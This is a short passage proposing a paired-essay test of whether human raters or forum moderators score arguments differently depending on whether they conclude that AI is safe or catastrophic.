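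The researchers could also test the raters with pairs of short essays that make the same mistake, such as giving two outcomes equal odds just because there are two of them. One essay in each pair would conclude that AI is safe and the other that it will kill everyone. Each rater would see only one essay from a pair, to keep them from noticing the comparison. If a group of raters consistently marked the reassuring essays lower, the researchers would know roughly how much to correct that group's other scores. Forum moderators could take the same test before deciding whose comments to limit.
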